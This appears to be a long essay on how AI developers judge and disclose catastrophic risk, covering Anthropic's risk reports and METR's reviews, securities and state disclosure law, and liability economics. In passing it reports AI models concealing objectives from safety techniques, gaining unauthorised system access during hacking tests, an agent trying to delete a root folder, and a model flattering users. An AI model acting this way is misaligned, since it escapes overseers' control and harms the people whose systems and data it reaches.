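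Anthropic's risk reports show more closely how a developer judges risk, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several sections with access to private material. One section of the February 2026 report covered the danger that AI could speed up the development of dangerous technology by doing scientific research without people. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model at the time, posed a very low risk of this kind of catastrophe.

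Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the staff survey. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached the next danger level. The survey also described the capabilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see".

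Five employees nevertheless gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, though it read only summaries of the exchanges. Checking only the worrying answers can distort a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose six of the 16 really think the model is close to the threshold, ten do not, and two people in each group misread the question. The errors cancel, so the first count is still six. If the company then contacts only the six who gave worrying answers, it corrects the two who gave them by mistake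 but misses the two worried people who gave reassuring answers by mistake, and the count falls to four.

METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work. In its 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Overestimating AI in this way would have made staff too worried in a survey about danger, so the survey probably contained errors in both directions.

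In a summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests had found the model less capable and months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. Anthropic's judgment was apparently correct, but the survey was a poor reason for believing it, since a more dangerous model might have passed the same survey.

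### An estimate of 1.97

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had changed the threshold by August 2026. The main question was now whether AI had doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improved. Zinner explains that a doubling means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was already writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems.

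In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

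METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Insiders and outsiders therefore read the evidence similarly, but what Anthropic told the public differed from what it thought.

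If the error in an estimate of 1.97 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the true figure would have a 46% chance of being above 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance, but "not yet" still sounded more certain than the company was. The wording leans towards concealment, but only mildly, because the central estimate was below 2 and Anthropic let METR publish the discrepancy.

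Anthropic expressed increasing concern in later filings for its stock market listing. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in research until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had already missed one this way, and eight days later it said it had met the threshold. The 2 November admission describes ignorance, because although Anthropic had access to its own data, faster research takes time to show up in the scores of finished models.

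METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. Brinsa reports that most of the team thought Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers speed up, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

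Staff told Anthropic in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for computing power. But the figure is not absurd. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that researchers would need to work roughly ten times faster for overall progress to double. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, also concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold.

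Outside experts had underestimated the acceleration more than Anthropic had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Lifland and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called METR's result "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that AI researchers able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. All of them now expect this in 2027.

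Anthropic's private information seems to have been an advantage, even if the company was slow to see what it meant. Anthropic's public figure in August was closer to METR's later estimate than Greenblatt's was.

The August report also revised some earlier ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report, says that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings, meaning harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". The higher rating could simply reflect more capable models. METR had only Anthropic's internal report as evidence when it reviewed this rating, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says the company redacted nothing.

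A second revision is better evidence of an earlier mistake. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests, and in retrospect judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons less favourably. It had underestimated the risk during those months because it did not know that a safeguard was incomplete. A company can miss a fault like that without any motive to do so, but a developer expecting good news may check its safeguards less often.

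### What developers list and what they fix first

Company case studies show a few decisions in depth. Two studies of larger groups of developers show which risks developers focus on, but neither collected probability estimates.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 461,181 model cards, the short documents that describe AI models, collected from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developer had left the template's instructions in place. Only about 2% of all the cards therefore had substantive risk information. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,863 risks, which they compared with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 incidents in a database of harms reported in the news.

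Developers wrote mainly about technical problems, such as unreliable models, safety failures and bias, which accounted for more than half of the recorded harms. The topics researchers stressed, including governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, accounted for less than 15%. On this measure, developers had the better sense of what goes wrong. But both groups said little about malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents. Developers' knowledge of their models helps less in predicting these harms because they depend on what users do.

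The researchers used an AI model to extract and classify the risks, and its results matched those of human readers for 90% of a sample of cards and 84% of a sample of risks. A more serious limitation is that most people who upload models to Hugging Face have little in common with a company like OpenAI. Many are individuals with no legal department and no reason to write detailed documentation. An empty risk section may mean that the developer saw no risk, never thought about it or didn't bother to write it down. News reports also cover quick, visible harms more often, so the database is a poor guide to slow or rare ones.

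For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, systems that use tools and act with little supervision. Each came from a different product team and had worked on reducing risks. In interviews of about an hour, the developers ranked five risks relevant to their product and explained the order.

The developers gave priority to risks that threatened the product's performance, its adoption or the client's needs. Nineteen of the 35 discussed inaccuracy, which gets worse when an agent builds each step on the last. Ten worried that the systems their agents connect to could be attacked or damaged. IBM's security team had flagged one agent for "trying to find and delete root folder". Developers paid less attention to job losses and users' privacy. They were also reluctant to adopt precautions that delayed a launch or made the product less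 useful, and they lacked reliable ways to tell whether a precaution had worked.

This ranking seems to reflect priorities more than sincere optimism. A developer who ranks privacy last may know that the product threatens it. Making IBM pay for privacy harms would probably change the ranking, as Shavell's theory predicts. But developers also knew less about risks outside their daily work, and people don't take precautions against harms they haven't thought of.

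The study covers only IBM, and everyone interviewed had already worked on risk, so developers elsewhere may pay less attention to risk. The three researchers who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, though colleagues outside the company helped interpret the results. IBM's developers were building products for business clients, and people who train the most powerful models may see the risks differently.

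### Pauses and restricted releases

AI companies have sometimes accepted major disruption to their work because of a risk. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause, announced on 18 August, in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.

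OpenAI's pause in September shows that the company does not always explain away a danger. It lasted eleven days, which is a long time when rivals release new models every few weeks. But the pause followed an incident, so it shows that OpenAI responds to a clear warning and is only weak evidence of how well the company judged the risk beforehand. OpenAI had presumably thought its containment was good enough before the incident, and afterward it cut off live internet access during training and tested the containment continually.

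In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview before any disaster had occurred, saying that the model's hacking ability had improved sharply. It gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic gave up sales by doing this but also gained a great deal of attention, and some people suspected that it had exaggerated the danger.

That June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws. Anthropic's alarm therefore had a sound basis, though outsiders could not confirm all of it. The same month, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with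 safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

### Whether companies exaggerate

Critics suspected AI developers of exaggerating risks for commercial gain before Mythos. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. The company released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025.

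AI companies have a plausible motive to exaggerate risk. A warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its capability, and a large company can afford licensing requirements that would ruin a small one. But if companies routinely exaggerated, outside checks should usually find less danger than the companies announced. Epoch AI's review gave at most partial support to the idea that they exaggerate, and in August 2026 Anthropic's public account of its research speed was more reassuring than its private one.

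Some critics think Anthropic's leaders are too optimistic. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disputes Amodei's apparent belief that the risk can become "very small" without much international coordination, and argues that reducing it that far would take a slowdown of many years. Amodei offered to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that this precaution is too small.

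A company can also exaggerate one part of a risk while underestimating another. Warning that its model could do enormous damage in the wrong hands raises the estimate of h, the size of the harm, and makes the model sound powerful, but admitting that it is likely to lose control of the model raises p, the probability of harm, and makes the company sound incompetent. Commercial pressure should therefore favour warnings of great harm from AI in general and reassuring estimates of a company's own safeguards. This is a conjecture about incentives, but it would explain why critics can accuse the same company of both exaggerating and underestimating risk.

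### Forecasts that nobody has scored

Surveys do not suggest that people who work closely with AI think it is safer than other people do. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023 and found a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a vaguer and probably broader outcome.

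This evidence does not show whether developers underestimate the risks of their own products, which is the bias that matters for liability. The headline results of both surveys do not separate staff at the leading developers from other specialists, and people who fear AI may be more likely to study it. Someone can also think the industry is dangerous and still be too optimistic about their employer's next release.

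No one can yet say whether the superforecasters or the specialists are right about extinction. The two groups also forecast whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The specialists were somewhat less wrong, but forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting how much harm it will cause.

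The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a scored record of developers' own forecasts. Developers publish their judgments mostly in words. In the headings of its August report, Anthropic calls one form of misalignment "very unlikely" and says that harm from another is "likely to be mitigated". Without a stated probability, nobody can calculate how often something "very unlikely" should happen. The thresholds also change, so a forecast that Opus 4.6 would not replace an entry-level researcher cannot be compared with a later judgment about the pace of research.

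A few years of published forecasts could reveal a threefold bias in a developer's risk judgments. Suppose a developer published 30 forecasts, each giving a 10% chance to a different, independent failure, such as outside testers breaking a particular safeguard within a month. If the developer was well calibrated, about three of the failures would happen, and the chance of seven or more would be under 3%. If its optimism factor k was one-third, the true chance of each failure would be 30%, and the chance of seven or more would be 84%.

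A developer's estimate that a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe can't be checked directly. The closest available check would be the developer's record of predicting the events that might lead to one, such as a safeguard failure or an unexpected capability. But a developer could predict each of those accurately and still misjudge how likely they are to happen together.

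## AI companies' risk disclosures and when the law treats them as misleading

In August 2026 Anthropic said in a report on the safety of its models that one form of dangerous behaviour by them was "very unlikely". In October it warned people thinking of buying its shares that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both statements can be true, since an unlikely event can still be catastrophic.

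AI companies discuss risk publicly in four main places. One is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

| Where | Who relies on it most | Usual message |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Investors and their lawyers | A long list of things that could go wrong |
| System cards and risk reports | Customers, researchers and regulators | Test results and a verdict, such as "low" |
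| Safety frameworks | Regulators and legislators | What the company will do if a model becomes dangerous |
| Executives' interviews and essays | The public, politicians and recruits | Personal views, sometimes with a probability |

Shareholders can sue a company for leaving a risk out of a securities filing, but they rarely sue over an unnecessary warning, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, also tend to object when a company softens a warning with reassurance. But customers want assurance that a model is safe enough to use, and regulators want assurance that the company has its risks under control. A company can satisfy all these groups without making a false statement by listing risks in one document and safeguards in another.

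Warnings about AI have spread far beyond the companies that build it. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports. It found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, but many of the warnings were generic. A company that copies its competitors' warning may not have thought about the danger.

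### Anthropic's prospectus

A company selling shares to the public for the first time must publish a prospectus that lists the main risks to investors. Anthropic's list was 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list filled 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250.

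Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to judge risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well they follow its intentions. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

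Mills called the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly, so that it would sound like a normal company. They can disagree so sharply because a list of risks need not include their probabilities. A warning that AI "could" cause a catastrophe is true whether the chance is 1 in 5 or 1 in a million, so readers can't infer from it the estimates that people at Anthropic have given. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of human extinction within the decade above 10%, according to The State of AI, a small news site.

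Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus written for the public. The filing focuses on investors because the law requires companies to inform the people buying their shares.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, 19 November, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Investors may still have thought the danger was serious, since avoiding one company's shares would not protect them from a global catastrophe. They may face a similar choice with OpenAI, which submitted a confidential draft filing in June 2026 without deciding when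 to list, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*.

### When an opinion misleads investors

The prospectus is part of the registration statement that a company files before selling shares. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of an important fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company lied. The company's directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, which gives them some reason to question a developer's safety claims.

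A risk judgment is an opinion, and the Supreme Court decided how Section 11 applies to opinions in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out wrong.

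An opinion can lead to liability if the speaker does not hold it. As the law firm Akin Gump explains in *High Court Announces New Standard for Opinion Statements*, a speaker who says "I believe" asserts one fact, that they hold the belief. Investors must also show that the opinion misled them about its subject. If an executive called a model safe while privately thinking it was dangerous, and it was in fact safe, the insincerity alone would not be enough.

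A statement of opinion can also contain a false statement of fact. In the Court's example, a chief executive says she believes her company's televisions have the best picture available because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. If the company has no such technology, she is liable even if she sincerely believes the picture is the best. Similarly, a developer that says it judges a model safe "because independent experts tested it for six months" could be liable if that testing never took place.

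The Court's last category matters most when a company's optimism is sincere. Investors may reasonably take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker reached it. Morgan Lewis' *Omnicare Decision Clarifies Grounds for Section 11 Liability* describes the Court's example of a company that declares "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. The company may believe this, but investors would expect it to have asked one. By the same reasoning, a developer that says a model's risk is low without running the obvious tests may mislead investors even if it has no bad results to hide, so Section 11 can apply to companies that deliberately avoid finding out about risks.

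Companies don't have to disclose every doubt. According to the summary in U.S. Reports (2015), an opinion is not misleading merely because the company knew of "some fact cutting the other way". The Court gave the example of one junior lawyer who doubts that a practice is legal when six senior colleagues have approved it. An AI company could presumably leave out one tester's vague unease, but leaving out the considered view of its head of safety would be much riskier. Hubinger's estimate would be poor evidence that a company's disclosure was misleading, because it concerned AI in general and he made it publicly.

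Justice Scalia agreed with the result in *Omnicare* but thought the majority's rule on omissions went too far. In practice, the rule is hard to use. Investors must identify "particular (and material) facts going to the basis for the issuer's opinion", according to *Securities Act of 1933—Misstatements in SEC Registration Statements*. They usually have to do this before they can demand any of the company's documents, because federal law normally pauses such requests until a judge decides whether the case can proceed. So although a developer's private information is a reason to trust it, that information also makes the developer hard to sue. Investors must also sue within three years of the offering, and a rare disaster may not happen until later.

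### Forecasts and the safe harbour

Once a company has listed its shares, investors usually sue over its later statements, including those in interviews and system cards, under the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They have to show that the speaker meant to mislead them or was reckless. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not break the rule's ban on misleading statements, though a half-truth does. A developer that publishes nothing about a risk is therefore safer under this ban than one that publishes a partial account.

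The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 includes a safe harbour that gives forecasts extra protection from private lawsuits. A company is protected if it labels a statement as a forecast and includes meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. If it doesn't, investors must still prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. Most appeals courts that have considered the matter treat these two protections as alternatives, so adequate warnings can protect even a forecast that an executive knew was false.

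The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so it did not cover Anthropic's prospectus, but it may cover the company's future annual reports. An executive who sincerely believes a risk estimate that is 100 times too low does not know that it is false, and nor does an executive who cancelled the tests that could have shown the error. The safe harbour's actual-knowledge standard therefore protects some deliberate ignorance that could lead to liability under *Omnicare* if the statement were in a prospectus.

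A manager who only half believes a low risk estimate is almost as safe from liability as one who fully believes it, because it is very hard to prove that someone did not believe what they said. Courts also tend to treat general phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague for investors to rely on.

The protection covers forecasts but not claims about the present, so it doesn't apply to a false statement that a model has already passed a test. Courts may disagree about which part matters when a statement mixes the two, as a judgment about the danger of an existing model does. A warning also loses its value if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook because the company had warned that outsiders might misuse people's data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting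 firm, had done so. That precedent gave Anthropic a good reason to disclose its four incidents instead of warning only that its models might break into other people's systems.

### The bans in California and New York

Securities law protects investors, but a dangerous model may hurt other people first. Two states have banned misleading statements to any audience about the risk of AI catastrophes.

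*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models or about how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also must not misrepresent how well they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban seems to cover exaggeration too, since a statement that overstates a danger can be materially false.

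California's SB 53 exempts any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, which is its main difference from *Omnicare*. Under Section 11, a sincere but unreasonable opinion can escape liability if the company has disclosed its basis. SB 53 would not protect a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe but had no reason to blame every bad result on a faulty test. The statute does not say which side must prove whether the developer had such a reason.

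The ban is narrow because of how the law defines "catastrophic risk." The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a largely unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. Neither the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users nor the death in the Raine case would have qualified.

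Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the ban. Smaller developers must obey it too, but the statute penalizes only large ones, with a fine of at most $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more than the fine. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption while amending the bill.

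The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a nearly identical ban, with the same exemption. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Victims cannot sue under the ban. The governor signed the amended version of the act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

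According to the National Law Review, the original RAISE Act prohibited developers only from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents that the Act required. A developer that sincerely believed its optimistic statements could not have broken that rule. The amended ban also covers careless statements, and it applies to interviews as well as reports. It no longer mentions omissions, although leaving something out can still make a statement misleading.

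The exemption for honest and reasonable statements gives developers broad protection. Anthropic's August risk report was more definite in public than in private that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. A prosecutor could call that misleading, assuming research speed counts as a matter of catastrophic risk. But the private estimate was also below a doubling, so Anthropic would have a good argument that the statement was honest and reasonable.

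Penalties for misleading statements may also lead companies to publish less. One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* thought the ban on such statements would do more good than harm if the law also made developers publish enough detail. Another replied that developers already had reasons to avoid the subject. Both states require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so these companies can't stay completely silent, but a short summary gives a prosecutor fewer statements to challenge than a long one.

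In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects injury lawsuits to discourage developers from both investigating and disclosing risks. A truthfulness rule may do the same.

### Consumer protection and the FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a company's claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. The FTC need not prove intent to deceive, so an overly optimistic claim can still be deceptive even if the company sincerely believed it.

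The FTC and the SEC have acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when, according to the FTC, it was right only 53% of the time on general text. Evolv, which sold AI weapon scanners to schools, settled a case over claims about what its scanners could detect. Someone could check each of these claims against what the product did, which isn't possible for a claim that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

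In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as part of an investigation it had opened that summer. Curi (2026) first reported the story in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, and the agency confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation followed public scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed.

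The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). These documents would let investigators compare what the companies told customers with what their staff had recorded. The FTC can obtain them before it sues, but shareholders normally cannot. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

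A subpoena does not establish that either company did anything wrong. Even if the FTC proved deception, it usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, though it can order the company to stop and seek fines if the company disobeys. The FTC would also have to connect the statements to consumers. This is easy if a customer paid for a model because its developer called it secure, but harder if somebody else's use of the model injured a stranger.

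### One sentence, three cases

Suppose a developer writes in its prospectus, "We judge the risk that our model will help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack to be low." A year later, the model helps someone carry out such an attack, and the developer's shares lose half their value. The likely legal result depends on what the company believed and what its files contain.

| | Sound grounds | Contrary tests omitted | Disbelieved |
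|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' private estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Evidence in the files | 19 of 20 suitable tests were clean | The four most realistic tests found the danger, and staff blamed the tests | Staff gave the executives a forecast of 1 in 50, and they accepted it |
| Investors' suit over the prospectus | Probably fails | Probably succeeds if the tests were important | Probably succeeds |
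| Suit over the same words in a later annual report | Fails | Fails unless executives were at least reckless | Probably succeeds, unless the safe harbour applies |
| California's ban | Exempt | Depends on whether blaming the tests was reasonable | Violated |

In the first case, the attack does not prove that the judgment was unreasonable, because events with a 1 in 10,000 chance sometimes happen. Investors would need to find a false fact in the statement or a serious gap in the testing. Getting 19 clean results instead of 20 would not be enough, for the same reason that one junior lawyer's doubt would not.

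In the second case, investors suing over the prospectus could concede that the executives were sincere. They would need dated test records showing that the company had the results before it sold the shares, and evidence that investors would have expected its judgment to take such results into account. The developer would reply that the tests were faulty. Notes made at the time explaining the faults would help it far more than an explanation written after the attack. To sue over the annual report, the same investors would also need evidence of the executives' state of mind, such as a warning from staff that the explanation was unsound.

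The third case requires evidence that the company did not believe its published statement, such as the forecast itself, messages in which executives accepted it, or testimony from the people who briefed them. The investors and California's Attorney General would probably depend on an insider for this evidence, because the published sentence would look the same in all three cases. SB 53 makes it more likely that an insider will come forward, because it protects employees who assess catastrophic risks and report suspected violations to the Attorney General.

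Even then, the executives could argue that 1 in 50 is "low", a defense they could hardly have used if they had published a figure of 1 in 10,000. The law therefore gives developers a reason to avoid publishing numerical forecasts, which outsiders could use to measure their calibration.

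## What liability does when the developer underestimates the risk

Rules against misleading statements do little about a developer that sincerely and reasonably believes its own reassurances. Liability for harm seems better suited, because a victim suing under strict liability doesn't have to show what anyone at the company believed. But the threat of damages makes a developer careful only if it thinks it may have to pay them.

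### What optimism costs

In the earlier example, care of x reduces the probability of harm to 1/x², the harm is 4,000 and the best level of care is 20. Suppose the developer has an optimism factor of k, so that it believes the probability is k/x². Under strict liability it expects to pay

x + k × 4,000/x²,

which is lowest when x is 20 times the cube root of k. A developer with k = 1/8 therefore spends 10 on care, half of what it should. It expects to pay another 5 in damages, for a total of 15. The true expected harm is 40, so the true total is 50.

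| Optimism factor (k) | Care | Cost the developer expects | True cost | Damages that would restore care to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 4,000 |
| 1/2 | 15.9 | 23.8 | 31.7 | 8,000 |
| 1/8 | 10 | 15 | 50 | 32,000 |
| 1/64 | 5 | 7.5 | 165 | 256,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 2 | 3 | 1,002 | 4,000,000 |

Under liability, a developer that estimates the risk at half its true level raises the total cost by only 6%, because the money it saves on care offsets most of the extra harm. Underestimating the risk a thousandfold, a smaller error than NASA's managers made about the space shuttle, raises the cost more than thirtyfold.

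Optimism also leads to releases that should not happen. A developer that judges the risk correctly will withhold a model worth 25, because the full cost of releasing it is 30. A developer with k = 1/8 thinks the full cost is 15 and releases the model. Because it takes too little care, the true cost is 50, and society ends up 25 worse off. The same developer will go ahead with any release worth between 15 and 50, and each does more harm than good. Those worth more than 30 would have been worthwhile with proper care.

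### Raising the damages

Courts could in principle correct for optimism by dividing the damages by k. If a developer with k = 1/8 had to pay eight times the harm, it would expect the same cost as an unbiased developer paying ordinary damages. It would then spend 20 on care and withhold the model worth 25. When some injurers escape suit, courts can likewise divide the damages by the share of harms that lead to a lawsuit, and the two corrections multiply. If only one harm in eight led to a lawsuit and the developer also estimated the risk at an eighth of its true level, damages would have to be 64 times the harm.

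A court would have to know k to choose the right multiplier. If it wrongly applied a multiplier of eight to an unbiased developer, that developer would spend 40 on care, for a true cost of 42.5, and would withhold any release worth less than 60. A rough correction could still help. If half of all developers were unbiased, half had k = 1/8 and courts could not tell them apart, the best single multiplier would be about 3.3, which would lower the average cost from 40 under ordinary damages to 33.6. But courts would need to know how common and how strong optimism is to choose even that compromise, and no one has a scored record of developers' forecasts to estimate this from.

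The developer must also be able to pay. If its assets are 10,000, it can't lose more than that, however large the award. With k = 1/8, it would spend only 13.6 on care, and the true cost would be about 35.

American courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm. The usual test, which Ramakrishnan cites, requires outrageous conduct, such as an evil motive or reckless indifference to other people's rights. A developer that hides a danger fits this description much better than one that sincerely sees no danger, even though it is the sincere developer whose optimism needs correcting. The Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Total damages of eight times the harm would fall within that limit, but 64 times the harm would not.

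Courts would probably look for k in the company's own records. Staff would then have a reason to record high estimates, whatever they believed, or none at all.

### Other ways to model optimism

A constant factor is the simplest description of optimism. Scholars who have described it differently have given courts conflicting advice.

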